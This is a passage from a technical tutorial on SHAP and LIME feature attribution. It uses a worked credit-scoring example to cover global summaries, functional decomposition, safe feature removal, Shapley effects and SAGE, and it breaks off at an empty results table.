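This repair takes a lot of computation for large models because it requires finding which sets of features guarantee the output. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that for some logical circuits, exact SHAP values are easy to compute but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for this is unlikely. They propose ranking features by how often they appear in these sets, with more weight given to smaller sets, but this also becomes impractical when there are many sets.

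The logical approach also requires choosing which inputs to consider. Suppose the credit applicant needs 60 points for approval. If every combination of features counts as possible, only steady income and low debt together guarantee approval, and the salary account is irrelevant. If only combinations in the lender's data count, the account and low debt together also guarantee approval, so the account becomes relevant.

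### Claims about the model and claims about the world

Someone can test whether the program's score uses steady income by changing the input and running the program again. This test doesn't show whether steady income makes people repay their loans, because the credit formula could give the same scores and the same SHAP values either way.

A feature can matter to a good model even if it is unrelated to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressors and reports that both LIME and SHAP give them nonzero importance. Suppose repayment depends on income, but the lender sees only an applicant's total deposits and how much of that total was transferred between the applicant's own accounts. The transfers are unrelated to income or repayment, but the model can subtract them from the deposits to recover income.

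If an applicant's deposits are 3,000 above average and the transfers are 1,000 above average, the marginal SHAP values are +3,000 and −1,000. The negative value correctly describes the formula, but people who move money between their accounts are no less likely to repay. Conditional values don't solve the problem. If income and transfers follow normal distributions with the same spread, deposits get +1,750 and transfers get +250, so transfers still have a nonzero value, but with the opposite sign.

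Anyone hoping to learn about the world from an explanation should also retrain the model and explain it again. *Signal or noise?*, a study of neural networks that classify heart recordings, did this with different random seeds. All the models performed well, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52. An attribution from one of these models is therefore weak evidence about which parts of a heartbeat matter medically.

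*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) explains why retraining may give different rankings when features overlap. In the lender's data, a formula that uses the salary account predicts exactly as well as one that uses income. A faithful ranking must put the account first for the former and income first for the latter, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. No ranking that always places one feature above the other can therefore be both faithful and stable. An honest report would present the two features as tied or as one group.

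Because both methods query the model on inputs unlike real data, their explanations are also open to manipulation by whoever supplies the model.

To find out whether a steady income causes people to repay, the lender would need an experiment or a causal analysis of the applicants. SHAP values might suggest which features to study.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They organise the assumptions around five choices. Three apply to LIME or model-agnostic SHAP: what an absent feature means, what the prediction is compared with, and how the method alters the input. The other two concern methods that follow a path between inputs or pass contributions back through a network.

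For a LIME or SHAP explanation, this means stating at least:

- the question, the version of the model, and the output explained, including its scale;
- the features, with any bins, image patches or groups;
- the meaning of "absent" and, for SHAP, the value function and the source and size of the background data;
- the algorithm and its settings, such as the number of samples and LIME's kernel width;
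- how much the numbers varied across seeds and reasonable settings, and LIME's error on fresh altered inputs;
- whether the conclusions concern the model or the world, and what evidence beyond the attribution supports them.

For the credit applicant, a short report could read as follows:

> The score is 70 points, compared with an average of 40 for all applicants. Steady income accounts for 17.5 of the 30 extra points, low debt for 12.5 and the salary account for none. These are exact SHAP values, calculated by drawing absent features from all applicants, regardless of the values of the present features. Applicants with low debt average 50 points, and steady income accounts for all 20 extra points when the score is compared with that average. The values divide up the difference from an average and don't predict the effect of a change. We ran the model separately with high debt, and the score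 fell to 40. We have not studied whether income or debt affects repayment.

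## Combining local SHAP values into a global explanation

A lender can explain thousands of scores in the same way as one and look for patterns. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues set out the usual procedure in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). The user computes SHAP values for many inputs, with the same value function and background data each time. The results form a table with one row per person and one column per feature, and the user summarises the columns with averages or plots.

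TreeSHAP made this practical for large datasets. For example, Lundberg and colleagues explained a model that predicted kidney failure from 333 features. They estimated that model-agnostic methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain all the patient visits in that dataset.

The lender has only four types of applicant, all equally common, so the table shows them all. Its values are marginal SHAP values, with all applicants as the background.

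| Applicant has | Score | Income (A) | Debt (B) | Salary account (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Steady income only | 40 | 12.5 | −12.5 | 0 |
| Low debt only | 30 | −17.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 20 | −12.5 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average ignoring sign | | 15 | 10 | 0 |

### Mean absolute SHAP

The plain average of each column is 0, because SHAP values measure differences from an average and the positive and negative ones cancel. The usual summary therefore ignores the signs. For n people, the mean absolute SHAP of feature i is

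(1/n) Σ |φᵢ(x)|

which gives 15 points for income, 10 for debt and 0 for the salary account. Software usually shows these numbers as a bar chart, with the longest bar at the top.

The ranking depends on the value function. Conditional SHAP values split the credit for income between income and the salary account, giving both the same value. That value is 8.33 or 6.67 points in size, depending on the applicant.

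| Value function | Income (A) | Debt (B) | Salary account (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 |

Debt is now at the top, although neither the model nor the applicants have changed. Someone who reads only the conditional bar chart might conclude that the lender cares more about debt than about income. Treating income and the account as one feature restores the order, with 15 points for the pair and 10 for debt. The values of grouped features should be added for each person before the signs are removed. If one person's values are +3,000 for deposits and −1,000 for transfers, the pair contributes 2,000, but the separate sizes add up to 4,000.

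Mean absolute SHAP also combines the size of a feature's effect with the number of people it affects. Suppose the lender also subtracts 60 points for a past bankruptcy, which 1% of applicants have, independently of everything else. The SHAP value is −59.4 for those applicants and +0.6 for everyone else, so the mean absolute value is only 1.2. A feature that half of all applicants have and that is worth 2.4 points would get a bar of the same length. An analyst who keeps only the longest bars would drop the bankruptcy record, which affects those applicants' scores more than anything else in the model.

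Sampling noise also makes unimportant features look more important. Suppose the salary account's true SHAP value is 0 for every applicant, and KernelSHAP estimates it with a standard error of 1 point. The estimates fall on both sides of 0, but their average absolute value is about 0.8 points. Explaining more applicants doesn't reduce this, because the errors can't cancel when their signs are ignored. Only more samples per explanation or an exact algorithm will help. A simple safeguard is to add a column of random numbers that the model ignores and distrust any feature whose bar is no longer than that column's.

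### Summary plots and dependence plots

A SHAP summary plot shows the individual values instead of their average. It has one row per feature and one dot per person in each row. The horizontal position of a dot is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the person's value for the feature is high or low. Dots that coincide pile up. In the lender's plot, the income row would have dots at −17.5, −12.5, 12.5 and 17.5, with applicants with a steady income on the right. The row for past bankruptcy would have a dense pile just above 0 and a few dots far to the left.

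Lundberg and colleagues drew such a plot for a model of the risk of death, trained on 79 features of 14,407 people in a US health survey that began in the early 1970s. Age had the largest mean absolute SHAP value. Sex came next, and being a man raised the logarithm of the predicted death rate by about 0.6, the same increase as seven additional years of age. Blood protein had a small mean absolute value, but a few people with high blood protein had very large positive values. Many of the medical measurements had long tails like this, always towards higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues suggest this is because there are many more ways to die unusually early than to live unusually long.

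A summary plot shows each feature separately, so a reader can't follow one person from row to row or see why two people with the same value for a feature have different SHAP values. A SHAP dependence plot is better for explaining those differences. It shows a single feature, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the mortality model, the plot for systolic blood pressure rose most clearly between 120 and 140. At a pressure of 180, the SHAP values ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, which corresponds to multiplying the death rate by 1.2 to 1.8. When Lundberg and colleagues coloured the dots by age, they found that most of the spread followed age. The model treated high blood pressure as a worse sign in younger people.

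They interpret this vertical spread as the effect of interactions, which is right for marginal SHAP values. With conditional values, correlation alone can produce a spread. In the earlier model 10x₂, for example, two people with x₂ = 1 had conditional values of 6 and 14 for x₂ because their values of x₁ differed. TreeSHAP's path-dependent setting, the default in the 2019 paper, can produce similar patterns. The marginal setting is therefore better for finding interactions.

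Rows of the table can be as useful as columns. Lundberg and colleagues grouped people whose rows of SHAP values were similar, which gave groups with similar predicted risk for similar reasons. Clustering on the raw features would mean comparing years of age with units of blood pressure, but SHAP values are all in the units of the prediction.

They also tracked SHAP values over time, using them to explain the model's error on each case instead of its prediction. The model predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They trained it on one year of records and ran it on the next three. As a test, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the SHAP values for the room 6 feature changed clearly when it happened. They also found in the same plots a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary problem in the hospital's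 records that affected the feature for general anaesthesia. This is more convincing than the swap test, where they knew where to look.

### When a local value holds for other people

Suppose an applicant learns that steady income contributed 17.5 points to their score. Steady income contributes that much only for applicants who also have low debt. For those with high debt, it contributes 12.5 points.

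The reason becomes clear when the model is written as a sum of separate effects:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

This is a functional decomposition. The constant f₀ is the average prediction, each fᵢ is the main effect of one feature, each fᵢⱼ is an interaction between two features, and the sum continues up to an interaction of all features. Many such sums are possible for the same model, but a value function determines one of them:

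fᵢ = v({i}) − v(∅)

fᵢⱼ = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

These are the same bonuses that appeared in the proof that the Shapley value is unique, now calculated for every input instead of one. For the credit score and the marginal value function, they are

- f₀ = 40
- f_A = 15 with a steady income and −15 without
- f_B = 10 with low debt and −10 without
- f_AB = 5 if the applicant has both advantages or neither, and −5 otherwise.

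The applicant with a steady income and high debt, for example, scores 40 + 15 − 10 − 5 = 40.

The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, so

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

where each sum covers the interactions that include feature i. For income this gives 15 + 2.5 or 15 − 2.5. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, derive this formula for marginal SHAP values. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove it for any value function in which v(S) depends only on the features in S and equals the prediction when S contains every feature. They also show that each decomposition corresponds to exactly one such value function.

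A feature's SHAP value is therefore the same for two people if they have the same values for that feature and for every feature it interacts with. Income's SHAP value of 17.5 applies to everyone with a steady income and low debt. If a feature has no interactions, the two people only need to have the same value for that feature.

A model with no interactions is called a generalized additive model. It has the form f = c + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ), where gᵢ is the curve for feature i and can have any shape. As in a linear model, the order in which features arrive makes no difference, so the marginal SHAP value is gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(xᵢ)]. The dependence plot for feature i is therefore the curve gᵢ, moved up or down by a constant.

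The result holds for marginal values even if the features are strongly correlated, but for conditional values Bordt and von Luxburg require independent features. They tested the marginal version by training an additive model on US census data about commuting and running the standard KernelSHAP program on it. The SHAP values for one feature, a code for the area where a person works, lay almost exactly on the model's curve, even though the curve was a step function. A linear surrogate fitted over a range of neighbouring inputs would have smoothed out the steps.

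### What an average over interactions can hide

The decomposition also shows how SHAP differs from partial dependence plots, an older way of showing a feature's effect. To draw one for income, the lender treats every applicant as having a steady income and averages the scores, then does the same without a steady income. The results are 55 and 25, which equal the average prediction of 40 plus a main effect of 15 or −15. A SHAP value, by contrast, mixes the main effect with shares of the interactions. For this reason, *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) recommends estimating the whole decomposition instead of either summary.

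Hiabu and colleagues use a model of bicycle rentals to show what each summary can miss. Whether a day was a working day had no main effect, so its partial dependence plot would be flat. But it interacted strongly with the time of day. On working days, people rented more bicycles in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. A SHAP dependence plot would have dots above and below 0, showing that working days mattered, but it would not show that their effect depended on the time of day.

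Mixing main and interaction effects can also make a feature look irrelevant to a prediction it clearly affects. Hiabu and colleagues use the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.3. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the main effect of x₁ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction effect is −0.4, so the two cancel and x₁ gets a SHAP value of 0.

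They suggest taking the absolute value of each component before adding the shares, so that main effects and interactions can't cancel out. This gives 17.5 points for income and 12.5 for debt. They acknowledge that this measure lacks the theoretical basis of some other importance measures. For the credit score, it seems more informative to report the average sizes of the components separately, which are 15 points for income, 10 for debt and 5 for their interaction.

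For trees, Lundberg and colleagues compute similar values, called SHAP interaction values. Each person gets a square table with main effects on the diagonal and each pair's interaction split equally between the two matching cells. For the applicant who scores 70, income's row contains 15 on the diagonal and 2.5 in the column for debt. In the mortality model, these values showed that the difference in predicted risk between men and women was greatest at about age 60, a pattern that wasn't clear from the ordinary SHAP values. The table has no cells for interactions of three or more features, so it divides them among the pairs and main effects.

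With conditional values, some of these "interactions" have nothing to do with the formula. Knowing that the applicant has a steady income raises the expected score by 15. Knowing about the salary account also raises it by 15, and so does knowing both. The interaction between them is therefore 15 − 15 − 15 = −15, although the formula ignores the account. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, call this a redundant interaction, as opposed to a synergistic one, such as the lender's bonus for having both a steady income and low debt. They prove that neither SHAP nor its extensions to groups of features can distinguish the two kinds.

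Enouen and Liu also propose a test of whether to trust SHAP on a dataset. The user trains an additive model on the same data or on the original model's predictions. If the additive model does about as well as the original, interactions probably matter little and SHAP values are a reasonable summary. For the credit score, the best additive model is 40 ± 15 ± 10, which reproduces 93% of the variation in the scores but is off by 5 points for everyone.

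The test is quick and worth running, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the combined SHAP values explain the whole model. Two models can be equally accurate and still make different predictions, so it is better to test how well an additive model imitates the original than to compare their accuracy. Enouen and Liu also prove that correlated features can create redundant interactions in an additive model, so conditional SHAP values may mix several effects even when the additive model fits perfectly. Marginal SHAP values don't have this problem, but they depend on predictions for unrealistic inputs, where the additive model may imitate the original poorly.

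The amount of interaction between features varies widely across models. Bordt and von Luxburg measure it as the average number of features per component, weighted by the component's magnitude. Leaving out the constant, the credit score has a value of (15 + 10 + 2·5)/30 = 1.17, and an additive model has a value of 1. On four datasets, additive models were fairly accurate compared with forests and boosted trees. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of the most similar training cases, was often less accurate than the additive model but had far more interaction. Its predictions are still easy to explain by listing those cases. A high value therefore means that one number per feature describes the model poorly, though the model may be easy to explain in another way.

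Estimating the full decomposition becomes difficult when many features interact. In an artificial test, Bordt and von Luxburg could precisely estimate an interaction of three features. With seven features, they could detect the interaction but would have needed an impractical number of samples to measure it. With too few samples, the estimates also showed main effects that didn't exist.

### Dropping features with small averages

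Analysts sometimes use mean absolute SHAP to decide which features to remove from a model. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that, with marginal SHAP values, a model may still use a feature whose average is small or even exactly 0.

Their counterexample has two features, and all the data lie on a ring. On the ring, the function clearly depends on both features, but the SHAP value of the first feature is 0 at every point. They found the function by dividing the plane into a grid and using a linear program, a standard optimization method. They could use a linear program because SHAP values are a linear function of the model's outputs. They constrained the first feature's SHAP value to be 0 wherever there was data, and maximized how much the function depended on that feature.

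The same thing can happen in a much smaller example. Suppose a lender records whether each applicant's income rose, fell or stayed the same, and also has a flag that is "yes" if it stayed the same. Income stayed the same for half of the applicants, rose for a quarter and fell for a quarter.

| Income | Flag | Share of applicants | Score | SHAP value of income change | SHAP value of flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
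| Rose | no | 25% | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Fell | no | 25% | 40 | 0 | −10 |
| Unchanged | yes | 50% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Rose | yes | 0 | 20 | −20 | −10 |
| Fell | yes | 0 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Unchanged | no | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

For an applicant whose income rose, the average score is 50 with no features present. If income change is added first, the flag is "yes" half the time, so the expected score falls to the average of 60 and 20, which is 40. If income change is added after the flag, the expected score rises from 50 to 60. The 10-point loss and 10-point gain cancel, and the effects also cancel for every other applicant who can exist.

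If an analyst dropped income change because its mean absolute SHAP value is 0, only the flag would remain. The flag has the same value whether an applicant's income rose or fell, so the scores of 60 and 40 would both become 50.

Ordinary training would rarely produce such an exact cancellation. But no training example looks like the last three rows, so training doesn't determine their scores, and these scores affect the averages. A feature's bar could therefore be much too small by accident.

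### Shuffling each column first

The remedy is to include the impossible rows in the average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define an extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of all the others. Sampling from it takes only one extra step:

1. Take the data table and randomly shuffle each column separately.
2. Use the shuffled table both as background data and as the set of inputs to explain.
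3. Compute the SHAP values and average their sizes as usual.

After shuffling, all six rows in the example occur. A quarter of the shuffled applicants have a flag of "yes" and an income that rose or fell, and for them income change has a SHAP value of 20 or −20. Its mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 5 points, so the analyst can see that it shouldn't be dropped. For the original credit score, the averages are still 15, 10 and 0, and the analyst can safely drop the salary account because the formula doesn't use it.

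Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature has a SHAP value of 0 for every possible combination of the features' values if and only if the model ignores it on all those combinations. They also prove a version for small averages. Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are d features, and feature i has a mean absolute SHAP of at most ε on the extended distribution. Then some function g that doesn't use feature i satisfies

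average of (f − g)² < d²ε

where the average is again over the extended distribution. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with an additional term for sampling error. It applies to KernelSHAP's output directly, so it doesn't depend on how closely that output matches the true SHAP values.

The functional decomposition explains the factor d². After shuffling, the features are independent, so the components are uncorrelated and their average squares add up. The best g leaves out every component that includes feature i, and its error is the sum of the average squares of those components. The SHAP value contains the same components but divides each by the number of features in it, so its average square is at least 1/d² of that sum. When outputs lie between 0 and 1, no SHAP value can exceed 1 in absolute value, so its square is never larger than its absolute value, which leads to the bound with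 ε.

With 50 features, d² is 2,500. Predicting ½ for everyone already has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0001. By the same argument, 4 can replace d² if no interaction involves more than two features. Boosted trees of depth 2 have this property, because no path through such a tree uses more than two features.

The guarantee applies to shuffled data, which can differ greatly from the real data. For example, if ten yes/no features are always equal, and each is "yes" half the time, then real rows are either all "yes" or all "no". These are only 2 of the 1,024 combinations that shuffling produces, so the average error on real rows could be up to 512 times the average error on shuffled rows. The error on real rows is easy to check directly by averaging the model's output over random values of the feature and comparing the result with the original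 predictions.

A large average doesn't show that a feature is necessary either. If the credit formula used the average of income and the salary account, each would get 7.5 points, but the lender could drop either one and rewrite the formula to use the other without changing any real score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say there are better methods for selecting features, and they offer shuffling as a correction for people who already use SHAP for that.

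Dropping a feature also doesn't remove its influence from the data. Hiabu and colleagues simulated salaries in which men worked ten hours a week more than women on average, each hour added one unit of pay, and men received another 20 units for being men. The model's predictions for men and women differed by about 30 units. Retraining without sex as a feature left the gap unchanged, because working hours revealed the person's sex. When they instead kept the original model and removed every component that included sex, the gap fell to 10.6, close to the 10 units due to hours. This assumes the model has separated the two effects correctly, which is difficult when they almost always occur together.

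### Rankings of a model and of the world

Readers of a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values may take the features at the top to be the real causes of the outcome. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested how well such rankings recover the process that generated the data.

They created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, where the typical correlation was about 0.2 but some were much stronger. On each dataset they trained a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. They ranked the features using SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when one column is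 shuffled. They compared each ranking with the ranking of the true weights, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

With independent features, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. With correlated features, the median rank correlation for the top ten features typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten. Putting ten features in random order would give an average rank correlation of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.33, so a value of 0.3 is little better than what chance often produces.

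Cickovic and Serafino conclude that explanation methods become unreliable when features are correlated. But they compare the explanation method's ranking of features with the ranking by true weights, rather than with the ranking by importance in the trained model. A poor result could therefore mean that the model learned something different from the true process, that the explanation misdescribed the model, or both.

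In the credit score example, if repayment depends on income but the trained model uses the salary account instead, marginal SHAP gives the account 15 points and income 0. This correctly ranks the features by how much the model uses them, but not by how much they affect repayment. Random forests often substitute correlated features for each other, which probably explains some of the disagreement in the experiment.

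The linear regression can help separate the two kinds of failure. For a linear model, a feature's mean absolute marginal SHAP value is the size of its fitted coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean. If all features have the same spread, the SHAP ranking therefore matches the ranking of coefficient sizes, even when features are correlated. With 50,000 rows, the fitted coefficients should also be accurate. If the noise and the feature have the same standard deviation, a coefficient's standard error is about 0.004 when its feature is independent of the others, and only 0.01 when the other features predict 80% of its variation. A large disagreement for the linear regression would therefore point to unequal spreads, nearly tied weights or the way the explanations were computed, rather than a poor fit.

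The experiment is good evidence that an analyst shouldn't use the explanation of one trained model to find out what drives an outcome. It is weaker evidence that SHAP misdescribes the model. A test of that would compare the explanations with the regression's fitted coefficients, or with the effect of changing each input of the other models. Cickovic and Serafino's advice is useful in either case. They suggest grouping related features (such as those about credit behaviour), reporting importance by group, and examining how the model's outputs change when its inputs do.

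### Choosing a few LIME explanations

LIME's weights can be averaged in the same way as SHAP values. Suppose a feature counts as present when an altered applicant has the same value as the original one, as in the package's default for tables. With a kernel width of 1, income's absolute weight is 34.6 for applicants with low debt and 25.4 for those with high debt, so its mean is 30. The mean absolute weight for debt is 20. Both are twice the corresponding SHAP averages because "absent" means something different in each method. A different kernel width changes the individual weights but not these averages, because it raises the absolute weight in one group by as much as it lowers it in the other.

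Ribeiro and colleagues take a different approach to explaining a whole model. Their method, SP-LIME, picks a small number of complete explanations for a person to read. It first computes LIME explanations for all n inputs and records the size of each weight, Wᵢⱼ for feature j in explanation i. The importance of a feature is then

Iⱼ = √(Σ Wᵢⱼ), summed over all n explanations

The square root makes the differences between features' scores smaller but doesn't change their order, so this ranks features exactly as the mean absolute weight does.

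The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. SP-LIME looks for the B explanations with the greatest coverage, which is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them. A feature counts once however often it appears, so a second explanation with the same features adds nothing. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the explanation that increases coverage the most. This greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

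For example, suppose four words have importances of 2, 3, 3 and 2, and the budget is two explanations. One explanation contains the first two words, one the middle two, and one the last two. The greedy method picks the middle pair first, which covers 6, and can then add only 2 more, for a total of 8. The best choice is the two outer pairs, which cover all 10.

The guarantee applies to coverage, not to how well the reader understands the model. Coverage ignores the sign and size of a weight in the chosen explanation. All four types of credit applicant have explanations that contain both income and debt, so any one of them achieves full coverage. Adding an applicant with high debt wouldn't increase the coverage SP-LIME measures, so SP-LIME has no reason to include one, and the reader would miss the interaction. Rare features also get low importance, as they do with mean absolute SHAP. But a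 complete explanation shows which features occurred together in a real case, which a bar chart or summary plot can't show. For images, the importance formula needs some changes, because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in another.

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested SP-LIME with simulated users. They added ten artificial features that were related to the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5. The simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations it was shown, and picked the forest that had fewer predictions depending on distrusted features. Across 800 runs, the user picked the better forest more often with explanations selected by SP-LIME than with randomly selected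 LIME explanations, especially when it saw only a few.

They then recruited people through Mechanical Turk to choose between two classifiers of posts about Christianity and atheism. Researchers had removed many misleading words from one classifier's training data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the original newsgroups | Accuracy on new religious websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 94.0% | 57.3% |
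| Cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the usual test accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants, and each participant saw explanations of six posts, with six words in each explanation. Most participants chose the better classifier in every version, and considerably more did so when SP-LIME selected the posts than when the posts were selected at random.

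In another experiment, people improved the worse classifier by marking words that it shouldn't use. Ten participants each saw ten explanations, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without the words each person had marked. Five new participants then repeated the process on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more did so on each of the next 50, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the new websites rose, and it rose more with SP-LIME than with random selection. Participants removed about 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with random selection.

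These experiments are stronger than the one with wolves and huskies, because they include a comparison group and measure performance on new data. They also isolate the benefit of choosing explanations well, since the random version used LIME too. But the task was favourable, because the misleading words were common and anyone could see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. A lender's analyst would have a harder time with a credit model, where a misleading feature may look as reasonable as a useful one.

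## Computing Shapley values of a global quantity

Mean absolute SHAP combines many separate explanations. A user can also explain the whole population at once by using the Shapley formula to divide a population-wide quantity, such as the variance of all applicants' scores or the model's accuracy, instead of one applicant's 30 points. The players are still the features, but v(S) is a single number for the whole population.

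### Dividing the variance

Shapley effects divide the variance of the model's output. Their value function is

v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S])

The expression inside the brackets is the conditional value function, the best guess of an applicant's score given only the features in S. v(S) measures how much this guess varies between applicants. According to *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), Art Owen proposed the idea in 2014 for sensitivity analysis, which studies how the inputs of a computer simulation affect its output. Song, Nelson and Staum added a sampling algorithm in 2016.

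The lender's four scores of 70, 40, 30 and 20 have a variance of 350. This calculation leaves out the salary account for now. If only income is known, the best guess is 55 or 25, and these guesses have a variance of 225. If only debt is known, the best guess is 50 or 30, and the variance is 100. Income therefore adds 225 if it comes first and 250 if it comes second, an average of 237.5. Debt adds 100 if it comes first and 125 if it comes second, an average of 112.5.

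Owen and Prieur, in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016), give a rule for independent features. The variance splits into one part for each main effect and each interaction, and the Shapley value divides each interaction's part equally among the features involved. Here the parts are 15² = 225 for income, 10² = 100 for debt and 5² = 25 for their interaction, so income and debt each get 12.5 from the interaction.

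Shapley effects can't be negative, because extra information never reduces the variance of the best guess. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) divides the effects by the total variance, so they add up to 1 and can be read as shares. Income accounts for 68% of the variance and debt for 32%.

Measured by variance, income is 2.1 times as important as debt, compared with 1.5 times by mean absolute SHAP, mainly because variance squares the size of each effect. Both measures rank the features in the same order here, but squaring can change the order because it gives more weight to a feature that changes a few people's scores by a lot.

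### Dividing the accuracy

Shapley effects depend only on the model's output, so they can't show whether a feature helps the model predict anything. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, divide the model's predictive power instead. Their method, SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE), uses the value function

v(S) = E[ℓ(E[f(X)], Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)]

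where Y is the actual outcome, ℓ is a loss such as squared error, and f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The first term is the expected loss from giving everyone the average prediction. The second is the expected loss when the features in S are known, so v(S) is the fall in loss.

If the outcome equals the lender's score and the loss is squared error, the loss falls from 350 to 125 when income is known, to 250 when debt is known, and to 0 when both are. SAGE then again gives 237.5 for income and 112.5 for debt. Covert and colleagues show that the two methods agree under squared error whenever f is the best possible predictor of Y.

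They can differ sharply when the model is worse than that. Suppose the lender still uses the same formula, but the true outcome is 55 for applicants with a steady income and 25 for the rest, regardless of debt.

| Measure | Income (A) | Debt (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 15 | 10 |
| Shapley effect | 237.5 | 112.5 |
| SAGE | 212.5 | −112.5 |

Giving everyone a score of 40 produces an average squared error of 225, while the lender's formula produces 125. Taking debt into account raises the error by 100 if debt comes first and by 125 if it comes second, so its SAGE value is −112.5. Debt strongly influences the score, but the score would be more accurate without it. Mean absolute SHAP can't show this loss of accuracy because it doesn't use the outcomes.

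If a classifier uses cross-entropy loss and outputs the true probabilities, v(S) is the mutual information between the outcome and the features in S, which is how much those features reduce uncertainty about the outcome.

### The SAGE algorithm

SAGE estimates its values by sampling:

1. Draw a random applicant with features x and outcome y, and a random order of the features.
2. Compute the loss of the average prediction for this applicant.
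3. Add the applicant's feature values one at a time in that order. After each addition, fill in the absent features from m background rows, average the m predictions, and compute the loss of that average.
4. Credit each feature with the fall in loss when it was added.
5. Repeat n times and average the credits.

As with KernelSHAP, the variance of the estimates falls in proportion to 1/n, and the same stopping rule works.

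Unlike permutation sampling for ordinary SHAP values, SAGE needs many background rows per pass, because the loss isn't linear in the prediction. For example, when only a steady income is known, the correct prediction is 55, but a single background row gives 40 or 70, which makes the average squared loss too high by 225. With m independent rows the excess is 225/m, or about 0.4 for the 512 rows that Covert and colleagues used on several datasets.

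SAGE is defined with conditional draws, but the experiments in its paper use marginal draws, which are much easier to make. Marginal draws weaken the link between SAGE values and the information in the data, but they ensure that a feature the model ignores always gets a value of 0.

### When averaging local values is exact

SAGE is also an average of local explanations, but these explanations divide each applicant's loss among the features. For one applicant, let v(S) be the fall in loss when the features in S are known. The SAGE value function is the average of v(S) over all applicants. Because the Shapley value is linear, the average of the applicants' Shapley values is exactly the Shapley value of this average function.

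The table shows this for squared loss, with outcomes equal to the lender's scores.

| Applicant has | Loss at the average prediction | To income (A) | To debt (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 900 | 537.5 | 362.5 |
| Steady income only | 0 | −62.5 | 62.5 |
| Low debt only | 100 | 237.5 | −137.5 |
| Neither | 400 | 237.5 | 162.5 |
| Average | 350 | 237.5 | 112.5 |

The second applicant scores exactly 40, the same as the average prediction, so that prediction has no error. Adding the steady income first raises the prediction to 55 and makes it less accurate, which explains the negative value.

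A user can therefore compute the same numbers in two ways. Explaining each applicant's loss separately also shows whose predictions a feature helps or harms, but Covert and colleagues found that it took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs as SAGE. They required each local explanation to be accurate by itself, and they acknowledge that a looser standard would narrow the gap.

Mean absolute SHAP has no such guarantee, because taking absolute values isn't a linear operation. The averages of 15 and 10 points add up to 25, but the scores differ from their mean by only 15 points on average. The Shapley formula can divide those 15 points directly. On average, the best guess of the score is 15 points from 40 when only income is known, 10 when only debt is known, and 15 when both are known, so income gets 10 points and debt gets 5. Covert and colleagues accordingly describe mean absolute SHAP as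 a heuristic. It still describes reasonably well how far each feature typically moves the output, but the axioms that justify each SHAP value don't justify averaging their absolute values.

### How well SAGE tracks accuracy

In their main experiment, Covert and colleagues tested whether the total importance of a set of features predicts how well a model does with only those features. They used five datasets, on bank marketing, bicycle rentals, credit quality, breast cancer and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they drew thousands of random sets of features, retrained the model on each set, and correlated its performance with the set's total importance.

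| Method | Bank | Bicycles | Credit | Cancer | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
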